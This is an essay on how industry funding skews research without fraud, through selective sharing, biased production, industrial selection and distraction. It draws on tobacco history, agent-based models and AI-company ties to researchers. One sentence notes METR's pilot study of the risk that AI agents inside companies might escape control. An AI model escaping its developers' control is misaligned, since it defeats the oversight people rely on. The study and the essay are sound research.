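# Selective sharing and biased production in industry-funded AI research

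## How can true findings mislead policy makers?

Selective sharing and biased production are two ways of misleading people about science using only genuine results. In selective sharing, a company promotes only the independent research that suits it. In biased production, it runs or funds studies that use sound methods, but publishes only the favourable ones. Both tactics exploit chance variation in results. Where the evidence is noisy, as it often is in medicine, a single sound study can point either way, so a large body of good research on a harmful product will usually include some studies that find no harm. Someone who sees mainly those studies, rather than the full evidence, will tend towards the wrong conclusion even if every study they see is accurate.

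The philosophers Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner turned this idea into a computer model in *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2020). Their example is the tobacco industry's campaign, which the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway described in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010). Oreskes and Conway named the campaign the tobacco strategy, meaning an industry's use of real scientific results to create doubt about the harm its product does.

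### The tobacco companies' campaign

In December 1952 *Reader's Digest*, then the world's biggest magazine by circulation, ran an article called "Cancer by the Carton". In 1953 doctors at Sloan-Kettering Memorial Hospital showed that cigarette tar caused malignant tumours in mice, and newspapers across the United States reported the finding. Paul Hahn, the president of American Tobacco, telegraphed the heads of the other large companies, and on 14 December they met at the Plaza Hotel in New York with the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. Liggett was the only big manufacturer to stay away, because its managers preferred to ignore the controversy. These details come from the US Department of Justice's *United States' Preliminary Proposed Findings of Fact* (2003), which presents the government's side in its later lawsuit against the industry.

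John Hill, who ran the public relations firm, persuaded the executives that they would do better to support science than to shun it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. On 24 December his firm proposed a joint committee to sponsor independent research on smoking and health, and the companies accepted four days later. They announced the Tobacco Industry Research Committee on 4 January 1954, in a full-page advertisement in 448 newspapers. They truthfully told readers that research pointed to many possible causes of lung cancer and that some eminent scientists had questioned the mouse experiments. They added that there was no proof that smoking was one of the causes.

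The sugar industry used this arrangement before the tobacco companies did. It set up a research body in 1943 to support its own position, as *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* recounts, and in 1954 the tobacco committee hired that body's first scientific director, Robert Hockett.

In April 1954, when the committee had barely begun to fund research of its own, it published "A Scientific Perspective on the Cigarette Controversy", a pamphlet of excerpts from scientific articles. Hill said the pamphlet was meant to present "the other side of the controversy". The committee sent it to 176,800 doctors and about 15,000 other recipients, including newspaper editors, broadcasters and members of Congress.

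The committee started with a budget of $1.2 million, and by 1999 the companies had paid about $473 million into its general fund, according to the US Department of Justice. Not much of this money went to the question that smokers wanted answered. In 1959 the committee's scientific director, the geneticist Clarence Cook Little, listed its research areas as heredity, infection, nutrition, hormones, nervous strain and environmental factors. Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* points out that the spending itself was useful to the industry, which could tell the public that even research on this scale had found no conclusive link between smoking and cancer.

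The committee, which became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964, also ran a separate fund for "special projects". In *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2009), the federal appeals court in Washington reviewed trial evidence indicating that the industry paid for these projects to get favourable results and friendly witnesses, for use in litigation and in support of its public statements. Internal documents showed that the manufacturers feared their own research on secondhand smoke would turn out badly for them, and they created the Center for Indoor Air Research to fund the work with an appearance of independence. There was also evidence that employees and lawyers had suppressed or concealed research. As early as December 1953, Timothy Hartnett, the president of Brown & Williamson, had named "how to handle significantly negative research results" as one of the roughest hurdles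 ahead.

### Two tactics, and how they differ from fraud

Weatherall and colleagues take their two definitions from this history. The pamphlet is their example of selective sharing, in which the company leaves the scientific record unchanged and changes only which part of it people see. In biased production, the company adds to the record by running studies in its own laboratories or funding them through grants, and it withholds disappointing results.

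The two tactics are best read as simplified parts of the tobacco industry's actual campaign, which did not always fit their definitions. The US Department of Justice alleged that many contributors to the pamphlet had close ties to the industry, so the research in it was not all independent. And a grant for work on heredity or infection need not involve hiding anything, since the results were unlikely to implicate cigarettes.

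Neither selective sharing nor biased production requires scientific fraud, meaning inventing data, altering results or rigging a method to give the desired answer. An auditor could check every study that a selective sharer promotes and find nothing wrong. Biased production is harder to excuse, but it resembles the common and innocent practice among scientists of leaving null results unpublished. Weatherall and colleagues also argue that outright fraud is a poor choice for a propagandist because it is riskier and often less effective than these subtler methods.

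The D.C. Circuit held that a half-truth can be fraud if the person telling it intends to create a false belief and to profit from what the misled person then does. The same court upheld the finding that cigarette manufacturers had conducted a fraudulent scheme, on evidence that they publicly denied harms they acknowledged in private. A campaign can therefore be fraudulent even if none of the studies it uses are.

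### How the model works

The model descends from one that Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal published in 1998 and that the philosopher Kevin Zollman later applied to scientific communities. Its agents are scientists who face two options. They know that option A succeeds half the time. Option B succeeds with probability 0.5 + ε, where ε is a small positive number, but the scientists know only that B is either better or worse than A by ε. A success is worth the same under either option, so B is the right choice, and the scientists have to find this out.

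Weatherall and colleagues illustrate the choice with doctors deciding whether to replace an old cancer treatment with a new one. For tobacco, A roughly corresponds to taking no action against smoking, and B to taking action.

Each of K scientists starts with a random credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, that option B is better than option A. In every round, scientists with a credence above 0.5 try B n times, and those with a credence below 0.5 try A n times, where n represents a study's sample size. They count their successes, share the counts with their neighbours in a network, and revise their credences. In one version, the network is a ring in which each scientist talks to two others; in another, everyone talks to everyone. The process stops when all the scientists are nearly certain of B, with credences above 0.99, or when they all favour A. In the second case, they can't discover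 their mistake because nobody is trying B any longer.

The agents revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, which determines how much a piece of evidence should change a credence. Suppose ε is 0.05, so that B succeeds either 55% or 45% of the time, and someone with a credence of 0.25 that B is better learns of a study in which B succeeded four times out of ten. Out of 1,000 situations that look the same to her before she learns the result, B is the better option in 250. About 16% of ten-try studies in those situations give exactly four successes, which leaves 40 situations. B is the worse option in the other 750, where about 24% of such studies give four successes, which leaves 179. The result rules out all but these 219 situations, and B is better in 40 of them, so her new credence is 40/219, or about 0.18.

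The same calculation has a compact general form. The odds on B are the credence in B divided by the credence in its being worse, and after each study

new odds = old odds × ((0.5 + ε) / (0.5 − ε))^(successes − failures).

Only the difference between the number of successes and failures matters. If the same person learns of a second study, with six successes in ten, the two differences cancel and she returns to exactly 0.25.

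Even though B succeeds 55% of the time, about 26% of ten-try studies will, like the one with four successes, show more failures than successes by chance. Such a result is spurious, meaning that the study was done honestly but happens to point to the wrong conclusion. The scientists can tolerate spurious results because they also see the more numerous results that point the other way.

Weatherall and colleagues add policy makers and a propagandist to the older model. The policy makers form beliefs but run no studies and influence nobody. They start out sceptical of B, with credences drawn at random from between 0 and 0.5, and each listens to k of the K scientists. The propagandist, who wants them to prefer A, sees every scientist's results and can reach every policy maker, but has no influence on the scientists.

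Under selective sharing, the propagandist passes on only those of the scientists' results in each round that favour A. A policy maker may already have received one of these results directly from the scientist who produced it, in which case she counts it twice. The model includes this double counting deliberately, on the ground that repetition gives evidence extra weight in real life. Under biased production, the propagandist has a limited number of tries of B, each with the same chance of success as a scientist's. The propagandist decides how to divide these tries into studies and reports only the spurious ones.

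Even a little selective sharing can change a belief. The policy maker who started with a credence of 0.25 is still at 0.25 after hearing of one study with four successes and one with six. If the propagandist then shows her two more genuine studies with four successes each, from scientists she does not follow, her credence drops to 0.13. Those two studies may well have been in the minority among all the scientists' results for that round, but she cannot see that.

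The policy maker also makes an important assumption, that she can ignore how each study reached her. She applies Bayes' rule correctly to what the study found, but a more suspicious reasoner would ask whether she would have heard of it had it found the opposite, and would discount it accordingly. Weatherall and colleagues describe their policy makers as updating rationally only in this more trusting sense. They accept that policy makers might adjust their reasoning to allow for filtered evidence, but leave that defence to future work.

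### What the model can show about tobacco

In many runs of the simulation, the scientists settle on the truth while the policy makers become almost certain of the opposite. The model doesn't include cigarettes, doctors or Congress, so its relevance to events in the 1950s is open to question.

Oreskes and Conway could show from the tobacco industry's own documents that the companies set out to create doubt, and that doubt persisted. It is much harder to show that the companies' efforts caused the doubt to persist. Smoking was part of everyday life, including among doctors and legislators, and the industry gave generously to politicians, so policy might have changed slowly whatever the committee did. Researchers can't rerun the decade without the pamphlet, but they can run a simulation with and without the propagandist and compare the policy makers' final beliefs.

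Philosophers often say that models this simple give only "how-possibly" explanations, which describe a way something could conceivably happen. Weatherall and colleagues make a stronger claim for theirs, which they call a "how-potentially" model. They consider it realistic enough to explore processes that could really occur, though well short of a full account of what did. They concede that modelling alone cannot establish that the tobacco strategy worked, but argue that the model and the archival record together give strong reason to believe the strategy was an important cause of the long delay between the medical evidence and the change in law and public attitudes.

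This seems a reasonable position, but it depends mostly on the archives, which contain the documents that show an industry choosing which results people would see. The simulation removes one objection, that showing people true results could never have done much damage, but it cannot be used to work out how many years of delay were due to the campaign and how many to habit or political money. The same kind of argument applies to another industry only as far as there is similar evidence of what its companies share and what they hold back. The question arises for AI companies because they both fund research on their own products and hold much of the data that such research needs.

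## When does each tactic work, and when does it fail?

To find out when selective sharing misleads policy makers, Weatherall and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of settings, with communities of 4 to 50 scientists and studies of 1 to 1,000 tries. They averaged the policy makers' credences at the point where every scientist was more than 99% sure of the truth. Policy makers lagged slightly behind the scientists when there was no propagandist, but became nearly certain of the falsehood across a wide range of settings when there was one. The averages exclude runs in which the scientists settled on the wrong answer (at most 10% of runs), so they describe how well policy makers learn from scientists who are right.

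### What helps a selective sharer

Selective sharing depends on other people's spurious results, so it works best where these are common. That happens when the better option is only slightly better and studies are small. Weatherall and colleagues point out that medical research often fits this description because human bodies vary so much.

More scientists produce more good evidence, but a policy maker has time to follow only some of them. If she hears from the same ten however large the field grows, the extra research mostly gives the propagandist more spurious results to choose from.

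Weatherall and colleagues compare the process to a tug of war. On average, the scientists pull a policy maker towards the truth and the propagandist pulls her away from it. Their appendix approximates both pulls, but the model's assumptions give exact averages if one measures belief in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds on B. A credence of 0.5 is 0 on this scale, 0.99 is about +4.6, and 0.01 is about −4.6. A given study moves a person's log-odds by the same amount, whatever she believed before.

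Suppose 20 scientists each test B ten times per round, and B's true success rate is 0.55. An average study has one more success than failures, so each scientist the policy maker hears from adds 0.20 a round to the log-odds of the truth. About 26% of the studies, or 5.2 a round, are misleading. The propagandist shares all of them, and together they subtract 3.18 a round.

A policy maker who hears ten of the scientists therefore gains 2.01 and loses 3.18, a net change of −1.17 a round. If she started with a credence of 0.25, five average rounds would take her down to about 0.001. Without the propagandist, the same ten scientists would have taken her above 0.999. If she hears all 20, the net change is +0.84 and she learns the truth, though more slowly than she would without the propagandist. The net change becomes positive at 16 scientists. In the simulations, some scientists start out testing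 A, which gives no information about B, but this reduces the gain and the loss in the same proportion.

Changing one assumption at a time shows how much each condition matters:

| Setting | Each scientist heard adds | Propagandist subtracts | Scientists she must hear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 scientists, 10 tries, success rate 0.55 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 16 |
| 40 scientists, 10 tries, success rate 0.55 | 0.2 | 6.4 | 32 |
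| 20 scientists, 10 tries, success rate 0.60 | 0.8 | 3.8 | 5 |
| 20 scientists, 100 tries, success rate 0.55 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 2 |

Doubling the community leaves the required share at about four fifths, but a policy maker who still hears only ten scientists now loses 4.35 a round instead of 1.17. Larger studies protect her because the honest ones become ten times as informative. The propagandist's influence hardly changes, because a spurious result from 100 tries is rarer but also more convincing.

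These figures come from a model that counts a spurious study twice when it reaches a policy maker twice. When Weatherall and colleagues ran the simulations without this double counting, they found similar patterns but a weaker propagandist, especially against policy makers who heard from many scientists. In the worked example, removing it lowers the tipping point from 16 scientists to 9, and the policy maker who hears from ten gains 0.42 a round instead of losing 1.17. Propaganda therefore works on a policy maker in her position only if repetition sways her, an assumption of the model that the simulations don't test.

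The length of the scientific debate matters too. Zollman had found that scientists often do better when they communicate less, because a sparsely connected community is slower to settle on a mistake. Weatherall and colleagues found that this slowness can harm the public. When the propagandist sways policy makers more than the scientists do, every extra round of debate takes policy makers further from the truth. With a success rate of 0.55 and studies of five tries, policy makers did better if the scientists all talked to one another and agreed quickly. With a success rate of 0.7 and studies of 20 tries, policy makers did better with the slower ring network, which gave them more time to learn.

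### When the propagandist runs the studies

Under biased production, having more scientists always helped the public, because the propagandist no longer used their honest work as material. Policy makers also did better when they heard from more scientists and when B was clearly superior, and worse when the propagandist had more money.

With a fixed budget, the propagandist did best by splitting it into the smallest possible studies. Suppose the budget is 50 tries a round, and policy makers hear from all of a community of ten scientists, whose ten-try studies together add 2.0. Fifty one-try studies produce 22.5 failures on average. The propagandist reports these and withholds the successes, which subtracts 4.5 and easily outweighs the scientists' results. Ten five-try studies subtract only 1.4. A single fifty-try study subtracts 0.2 on average, because about four times in five it doesn't favour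 A and leaves the propagandist nothing to report. Simulations with these settings showed the same pattern, and a propagandist who ran a few large studies could not mislead anyone.

No real regulator would find a series of one-patient trials that all failed very convincing. Weatherall and colleagues allow for this when they advise the propagandist to choose "the smallest n they can get away with". How small the trials can be depends on the standards of the field and of the people reading the results.

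They conclude that selective sharing is often the stronger tactic, particularly when the scientific community is large and the problem is hard. Such a community produces many misleading results at no cost to the company. The company's own research can be expensive, may not give the answer it wants, and may be dismissed once people learn who paid for it.

The worked example partly supports this view. To match the 3.18 that a selective sharer gets without running any studies, a biased producer running ten-try studies would need 20 of them every round, as many as the whole scientific community runs. That is 200 tries, whereas with one-try studies about 35 would be enough. So the ranking depends on how small a study can be and still be believed. It also depends on the expense of funding research and the consequences of being caught. Weatherall and colleagues argue for these two factors separately,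 because their simulations include no penalty for either.

### Journalists who give both sides

People who don't intend to mislead, such as broadcasters, also choose which results others see. From 1949 to 1987, the US Federal Communications Commission's Fairness Doctrine required broadcasters to cover controversial subjects in a balanced way. Oreskes and Conway argue that the tobacco industry used the doctrine to insist on coverage of research that suited the companies.

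Weatherall and colleagues modelled this by replacing the propagandist with a journalist, who is the policy makers' only source. In each round the journalist reports one randomly chosen result that favours A and one that favours B. If one side has nothing new, the journalist repeats that side's result from the previous round. They compared this "fair" journalist with one who reports two random results from the whole pool, and with one who reports everything.

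Fair reporting never improved the policy makers' beliefs, and in many settings it made them substantially less accurate. Their beliefs still moved towards the truth, because results favouring the better option are stronger on average, but they moved much more slowly. With 20 scientists, ten tries and a success rate of 0.55, a balanced pair of results adds only about 0.11 to the log-odds of the truth, whereas a random pair adds 0.40 and all 20 results add 4.0. People who give lectures or write literature reviews also have to select results, and Weatherall and colleagues warn that even a well-meant selection may not reflect the full body of evidence.

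### Would a careful reader be fooled?

The most serious objection to these simulations is that the policy makers treat whatever evidence reaches them as a fair sample. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky discusses how a less trusting listener should reason. He imagines a "clever arguer" who is paid to convince you that a box contains a diamond and who says only true things. Each sign of a diamond that the arguer mentions is genuine evidence. Yudkowsky explains in the comments that your confidence should rise while the arguer is producing signs and drop sharply when the arguer stops, because you then know there are no more to come.

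Suppose, using the model's numbers, that 20 scientists each run a ten-try study, and a propagandist shares only the five studies with fewer than five successes, which had 4, 4, 4, 3 and 3. A naive reader who starts with even odds and multiplies the evidence together gets odds of about 17 to 1 against the truth.

A second reader sees the same five studies but knows that the propagandist withheld 15 others, and knows the rule for withholding them. She can therefore infer that each of the 15 had at least five successes. A study has about a 74% chance of this if B is better and about a 50% chance if B is worse, so each withheld study multiplies the odds that B is better by 1.49, and all 15 multiply them by about 400. The five studies she sees give odds of 17 to 1 against B, so she ends up with odds of about 24 to 1 in favour of the truth, that B is better, even though none of the results she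 saw supports it.

So the propagandist cannot mislead a reader who knows exactly how the filter works, but she has to know both the company's rule for sharing studies and the total number it ran. If the five studies came from a total of 12, they should barely change her view, and if they came from ten, she should lean towards A by about 2 to 1. Real readers rarely know the total, unless there is something like a public register of studies, and a company has no reason to tell them its rule. They may still suspect selection, because in a fair sample all five studies would have fewer than five successes each only about one time in 800 if B were better, and one time in 31 if B were worse. But they could not infer from this how many studies were missing.

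Even people who know the total tend to correct too little. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment with 414 students in New York. A "sender" saw the colour of an urn, red or yellow, and lettered balls drawn from it. The letter A appeared on 45% of the balls in red urns and 10% of those in yellow urns. The sender earned more the more strongly a "receiver" believed that the urn was red, and could show the receiver only some of the balls. Everyone knew how many balls the sender had to choose from.

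When the sender had a single ball and showed an A, receivers put the chance of a red urn at 0.82 on average. When the sender had picked the A from 50 balls, they lowered this to 0.64, which was still too high. Fifty draws from a yellow urn will include an A more than 99% of the time, so if every sender had shown the best ball available, the A would have been almost no evidence of a red urn. A minority of senders seemed unwilling to mislead, which made the A somewhat more informative. Even given how senders actually behaved, receivers in the 50-ball version overestimated the chance of red by about ten percentage points on average.

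These receivers fall between the naive reader and the ideal one. They also had an advantage that policy makers usually lack, because Farina and colleagues told them how much evidence existed. The researchers did this so that any mistakes would come from how the receivers handled selection rather than from wrong guesses about the total.

A reader who doesn't know the total might rely on a rule of thumb about whom to trust, which can also do damage. In *Scientific Polarization* (2017), O'Connor and Weatherall changed the basic model of scientists so that each one discounts evidence from colleagues whose beliefs differ from her own. The rule seems reasonable, since someone who has reached a conclusion you think is wrong may well be an unreliable researcher. O'Connor and Weatherall suggest that something similar has happened in research on chronic Lyme disease, where two camps of doctors with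 the same aims have stopped believing each other's evidence.

Without the discounting, every simulation ended in agreement. With it, 50% of runs ended in stable polarization, 40% in agreement on the truth and 10% in agreement on the falsehood. O'Connor and Weatherall warn against taking the exact percentages seriously, because they depend on the simulation's settings. A sceptic who discounts a believer's results changes her mind more slowly than the believer does, so the gap between them widens and she trusts the next result even less. Once the gap is large enough, she ignores the believer completely. Even a milder form of discounting, too weak to cause permanent polarization, made agreement take two or three times as long.

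This would suit a propagandist very well, because the policy makers start out sceptical of B. If they discounted people who disagreed with them, they would discount the scientists who had found the truth. But the result applies only to distrust based on disagreement. O'Connor and Weatherall did not test what happens when readers discount a source because it has a stake in the answer or because its results look too uniform. The objection therefore refutes any claim that filtered evidence must deceive a rational person. It offers much less reassurance about legislators or journalists, who have little time and seldom know what evidence they haven't seen.

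### The problem in a different framework

All these simulations use the same stylised choice between two options, and their results might depend on it. The philosopher Klee Schöppl rebuilt the problem in *Industry Influencing Collective Scientific Reasoning* (2025), using a framework where scientists exchange pieces of evidence about a hypothesis. The simulated world contains nine facts, only some of which are informative about the hypothesis. The scientists know how all the facts relate to it, but have to discover which are true and pass them on to their neighbours.

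In a simulation of 30 agents, industry influenced a quarter of them. Under "misleading" influence, these agents shared only genuine facts that supported the wrong conclusion. This roughly doubled the community's average error between steps 10 and 50, compared with a community free of influence, even though the average includes the roughly 20% of runs in which no misleading facts existed and the influenced agents had nothing to share. A weaker "obfuscating" influence, which steered agents towards the least informative questions, also raised the error, because uninformative facts took up agents' limited time to talk.

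Schöppl describes the set-up as a best case. The stock of evidence is finite, and learning the same fact twice changes nothing. Once all the misleading facts are known, the industry's agents have nothing more to add, and by sharing those facts they have helped complete the record. The harm is therefore a delay, which is what the tobacco companies needed. In Weatherall and colleagues' model, by contrast, new spurious results keep arriving for as long as the scientists keep testing, and a policy maker can be misled indefinitely. Because the misled agents in Schöppl's model are themselves scientists, the findings also suggest that filtering can affect researchers as well as the outsiders who rely on them.

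### Larger studies and more sources

Weatherall and colleagues divided a fixed budget of 100 tries a round among different numbers of scientists. Without a propagandist, policy makers did equally well whether two scientists ran 50 tries each or ten scientists ran ten each. They did worse with smaller studies when a propagandist was present, which suggests that running fewer, larger studies is one way to resist propaganda.

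Scientists still have good reasons to run small studies. They have limited money, and universities and journals reward them for publishing often and for positive findings. Weatherall and colleagues propose that funders pay for a few large studies instead of many small ones, and that scientists get more credit for a large study with a null result than for several small, surprising ones. Alternatively, scientists could pool their small studies before publishing, so that a propagandist could not pick out the spurious ones.

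Policy makers can protect themselves by consulting more scientists and by noticing when someone keeps citing the same few studies although others exist. How much this helps depends on how much evidence they still haven't seen. In Farina and colleagues' experiment, when the sender had ten balls to choose from, letting the sender show three instead of one raised the correlation between the receivers' guesses and the truth from 0.26 to 0.62. When the sender had 50 balls, showing three instead of one made no significant difference. But the extra balls came from the same self-interested sender, so a policy maker who finds independent sources should do better than these receivers.

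## Can funding skew a field when nothing is suppressed?

Philosophers of science have described two ways in which a company's funding can mislead even when the outside researchers it pays are free to publish whatever they find. In industrial selection, the company funds researchers whose methods or topics already tend to suit it, and leaves them free to work. In industrial distraction, it funds accurate research on other causes of a harm, so that its own product's part in the harm looks smaller.

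### Funding the methods that suit

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) takes its main example from heart medicine. An irregular heartbeat, or arrhythmia, precedes most heart attacks, and many cardiologists hoped that suppressing arrhythmias with drugs would prevent the attacks. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who proposed the idea in 1979, warned that the drugs sometimes made arrhythmias worse. The Harvard group judged the drugs by whether patients died, while Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle judged them by whether they suppressed arrhythmias. Studies of arrhythmia suppression took days or weeks, while studies of deaths took years and cost far more.

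Drug companies chose to work with Morganroth and Winkle. They organised a conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration should evaluate these drugs and arranged for Morganroth to chair it. The researchers they funded published prolifically, wrote textbooks and sat on the regulator's advisory panels. By the mid-1980s even researchers without industry money were measuring the drugs' effect on heartbeats rather than on deaths. Morganroth had recommended the same methods before taking the companies' money, so he could honestly say that the money had not changed his views.

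Eventually a large trial did count deaths. According to Journal Watch, after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking either of two such drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%). Holman and Bruner cite an estimate that the drugs caused tens of thousands of deaths, and possibly hundreds of thousands. Many industry-funded researchers had leading roles in the trial that exposed the danger, which supports the view that they were honest.

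The companies did sometimes intervene. After Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Researchers with other views attended the conference but did not get to present them. So the history alone can't show that selection would have skewed the field without any pressure. Holman and Bruner therefore built a simulation in which money cannot influence anyone's judgement.

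They started from Zollman's model of a scientific community, which Weatherall and colleagues also adapted. Twenty researchers compare a drug with no treatment. The drug is worse, with a true success rate of 45% against 50% for no treatment. The researchers' methods differ, so the drug may succeed 42% of the time by one person's measure and 49% by another's. Researchers also differ in productivity, running between 50 and 100 trials a round. Occasionally one leaves, and a newcomer copies the method of someone already in the field, with a higher chance of copying researchers who run more trials.

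The company funds anyone whose method makes the drug look better than it is by more than a set margin, such as three percentage points. The money only buys extra trials, and no one switches methods or hides a result. Suppose that five of the 20 researchers use such a method and that everyone runs 75 trials. The five then produce 25% of the evidence and train about 25% of newcomers. If the company pays each of them for 100 more trials, both shares rise to 44%. Once newcomers have raised the number of funded researchers to nine of the 20, the shares reach 66%.

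In the simulations, even small amounts of funding made the community much less likely to settle on the better option, and larger amounts reduced the chance further. Variety in methods was harmful even without the company, because some methods happened to favour the drug. But if all the researchers used the same method, the company had no differences in method to select for.

Independent funding could make matters worse. Holman and Bruner added to their model a public agency that supports every researcher who runs more than 75 trials a round. About half of the researchers would qualify without company money. If the company pays for 20 extra trials per researcher, about 90% of those it funds will qualify, so the public money tends to go to the same people. This apparently fair policy made the community less accurate. When the agency did not count industry-funded trials toward productivity,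 its money helped considerably. In the heart drug case, many of the industry-funded researchers also had grants from the US National Institutes of Health.

The model unrealistically assumes that the company knows in advance how each method will turn out. Real companies have to guess, although Winkle's cancelled contracts show how they can correct a bad guess. The model also assumes that the drug is worse than nothing. If the drug were better than nothing, the same funding would push the field towards the truth, so a finding that industry has selected researchers doesn't by itself show that their conclusions are wrong.

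In an earlier paper, *The problem of intransigently biased agents* (2015), Holman and Bruner modeled a community of honest researchers with one permanently biased member. That one member was enough to stop the community from ever settling on the truth. One remedy they explored was to let researchers choose whom to trust. This remedy is harder to apply to industrial selection, which involves no dishonest colleague to avoid. The field could still become biased even if researchers followed every guideline on protecting whistle-blowers and the freedom to publish.

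### Accurate research on another cause

Funders can select for topics as well as methods. Coca-Cola paid for research on exercise and weight, partly through a group called the Global Energy Balance Network, and publicised other people's research on the subject. O’Connor and Freeborn (2025), in *Industrial Distraction*, point out that the company's scientific critics did not accuse it of fraud or of funding bad research. The critics worried that even good research on exercise could shift the blame for obesity from sugary drinks to inactivity.

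The tobacco industry similarly promoted research on asbestos, air pollution and coal smoke as causes of lung disease. In the mid-twentieth century the sugar industry funded research linking dietary fat to heart disease, while egg and dairy groups funded research linking heart disease to sugar. Each industry drew attention to a possible cause that another industry had reason to play down.

O'Connor and Freeborn explain the effect with a causal model, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each combination. For example, someone might think there is a 60% chance that sugary drinks are making a population obese and a 40% chance that inactivity is. Obesity has an 80% chance of rising if only one of these causes is at work, 90% if both are, and 10% if neither is.

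Out of 1,000 such situations, obesity would rise in 656, and sugary drinks would be a cause in 504 of those. Learning that obesity has risen should increase her credence that drinks are a cause from 0.60 to 0.77. Suppose good research then convinces her that inactivity is definitely a cause. Inactivity is a cause in only 344 of the 656 situations, and drinks are also a cause in 216 of those, so her credence falls to 0.63. The rise in obesity was evidence that drinks were a cause mainly because it needed explaining, and inactivity now explains most of it. She has reasoned correctly from accurate research, but if drinks are a cause, her credence has moved away from the truth.

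This version of the effect is weak when there is strong direct evidence against the product. If she had started out 95% sure about the drinks, learning about inactivity would have lowered her confidence only from 98% to 96%. But distraction can also change how powerful she thinks a cause is. In O'Connor and Freeborn's other example, she learns that inactivity alone leads to obesity 90% of the time instead of 80%, and that both causes together do so 95% instead of 90%. If she keeps the same estimates of how common obesity and its causes are, she has to lower her estimate of how often drinks alone lead to obesity from 80% to 50%.

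O'Connor and Freeborn argue that more accurate information does not always leave people better informed, because the company chooses a cause that the public had not been thinking about and supplies a great deal of information about it, but little about the other cause. This argument is good where research on the product is scarce or hard to find, but less persuasive where other funders have studied the product thoroughly and policy makers know their results.

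### How common are industry ties?

The most detailed measurements in technology research concern social media. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, examined 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records for authors who had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received their funding, or collaborated with their employees. They counted a tie as disclosable if it fell within the three to five years covered by the journal's rules.

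One study found disclosable ties for 49% of the papers it examined, but a reader could have identified a link to industry from the paper itself in only 20%. Of the 227 papers whose authors explicitly declared no competing interests, 42% had disclosable ties.

Most of the 1,210 authors had no such tie. The researchers measured support by counting the years in which each author received company funding or collaborated with company staff, and the top 10% of authors accounted for 79% of the total. Authors with six or more papers in the sample almost always had ties. Industrial selection would produce this sort of concentration, but so would companies seeking out prominent scientists, and the study cannot distinguish between the two.

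Editors with industry ties handled about a third of the papers that had academic editors, and the published papers disclosed none of those ties. Bak-Coleman and colleagues conclude that only about one paper in five was free of industry ties at every stage, when editors and an estimate for anonymous reviewers are included. The reviewer estimate is less certain than the other figures because it assumes that anonymous reviewers resemble the 82 who had agreed to be named.

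Papers with industry ties received about twice as much attention as the others, including citations, news coverage and mentions in policy documents. Companies may have promoted them, which would be selective sharing, but their authors may also have had better data or been better known.

Papers with ties also differed in topic. They were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation, which often used experiments with false headlines, and unusually rare in research on the dynamics of the platforms themselves. In the other three areas (mental health, political behaviour and social network analysis), their share was about what one would expect by chance. The pattern fits industrial distraction, because it focuses attention on users rather than the product. But companies may either have steered researchers towards the topic or supported people who were already studying it.

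Collaboration was the most common kind of tie behind the 49% figure, and a joint paper with a company's employee need not involve any payment. But public records miss a lot of funding. When the researchers checked editors' CVs, only 14% of the years of company funding listed there appeared in public sources. O'Connor co-authored this study, *Industrial Distraction* and the propagandist model, so the theory and the measurement come partly from the same small group.

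### Money and access in AI research

AI companies also support outside researchers. *哲学家呼吁学科期刊披露作者行业利益关系* (许, 2026), a report for *China Science Daily*, describes a growing network of consulting work, grants and fellowships connecting these companies with philosophers, some of whom also gain access to the companies' private data. UC Irvine's *Philosophers call for their journals to require conflict of interest disclosures* (2026) quotes O'Connor telling *Science* that there had been "much, much more connection between industry and philosophy" in the past five years.

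These accounts omit the sums involved, who chose the topics and who controlled publication. They establish that AI companies have the means to practise industrial selection, but showing that the companies do so would require comparing the researchers they funded with those they turned down. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, compares technology companies' funding of academics with the tobacco industry's. Craig Callender, a philosopher of science, recommends the paper but calls it already dated and its dataset "super small".

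Organisations that test AI models for danger have a particular reason to avoid money from AI companies. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems, depends mainly on donations from foundations and individuals, and gets a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. It has not accepted funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. In *Why donate?*, METR describes independent funding as crucial to its choice of research.

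However, METR uses large amounts of free computing credit from the companies for its evaluations, research and engineering. It also needs their cooperation. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in its pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside those companies might escape control. Elizabeth Barnes of METR says it also has to compete with the companies for staff and is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". Although METR has no grants from the companies for them to withdraw, they could still give it less access.

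Some donors fall between industry and independent philanthropy. Ahmed (2026) reports in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the United Nations acknowledged conflicts of interest after an investigation found that its AI panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. A foundation whose main donor holds AI shares may choose projects for reasons unrelated to the share price, so it is not simply part of the industry, but the donor still has a financial stake in what the research finds. It seems best to disclose the shareholding and to count such grants separately from company money. As with company funding, whether these grants bias a field depends on which researchers the funder chooses.

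### Should philosophers have to disclose their ties?

In July 2026 O'Connor and Callender published an open letter asking philosophy journals to require authors to disclose conflicts of interest. Leiter Reports' *An open letter calling for disclosures of conflicts of interest in publications* (2026) covers employment, consulting, grants and investments, as well as unpaid ties such as access to data or models and close relationships with company employees. More than 200 people signed the letter within days.

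Disclosure is already normal in much of science. Harvard's Nutrition Source cites a study in which 96% of 227 scientific journals required it. Some philosophy journals also require it, including Philosophy of Science, which published the papers on selection and distraction and states the requirement in its *Publishing ethics*. But in *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up*, O'Connor and Callender call such norms "basically non-existent" in most of the discipline. They attribute this partly to the fact that philosophers used to receive little private research money.

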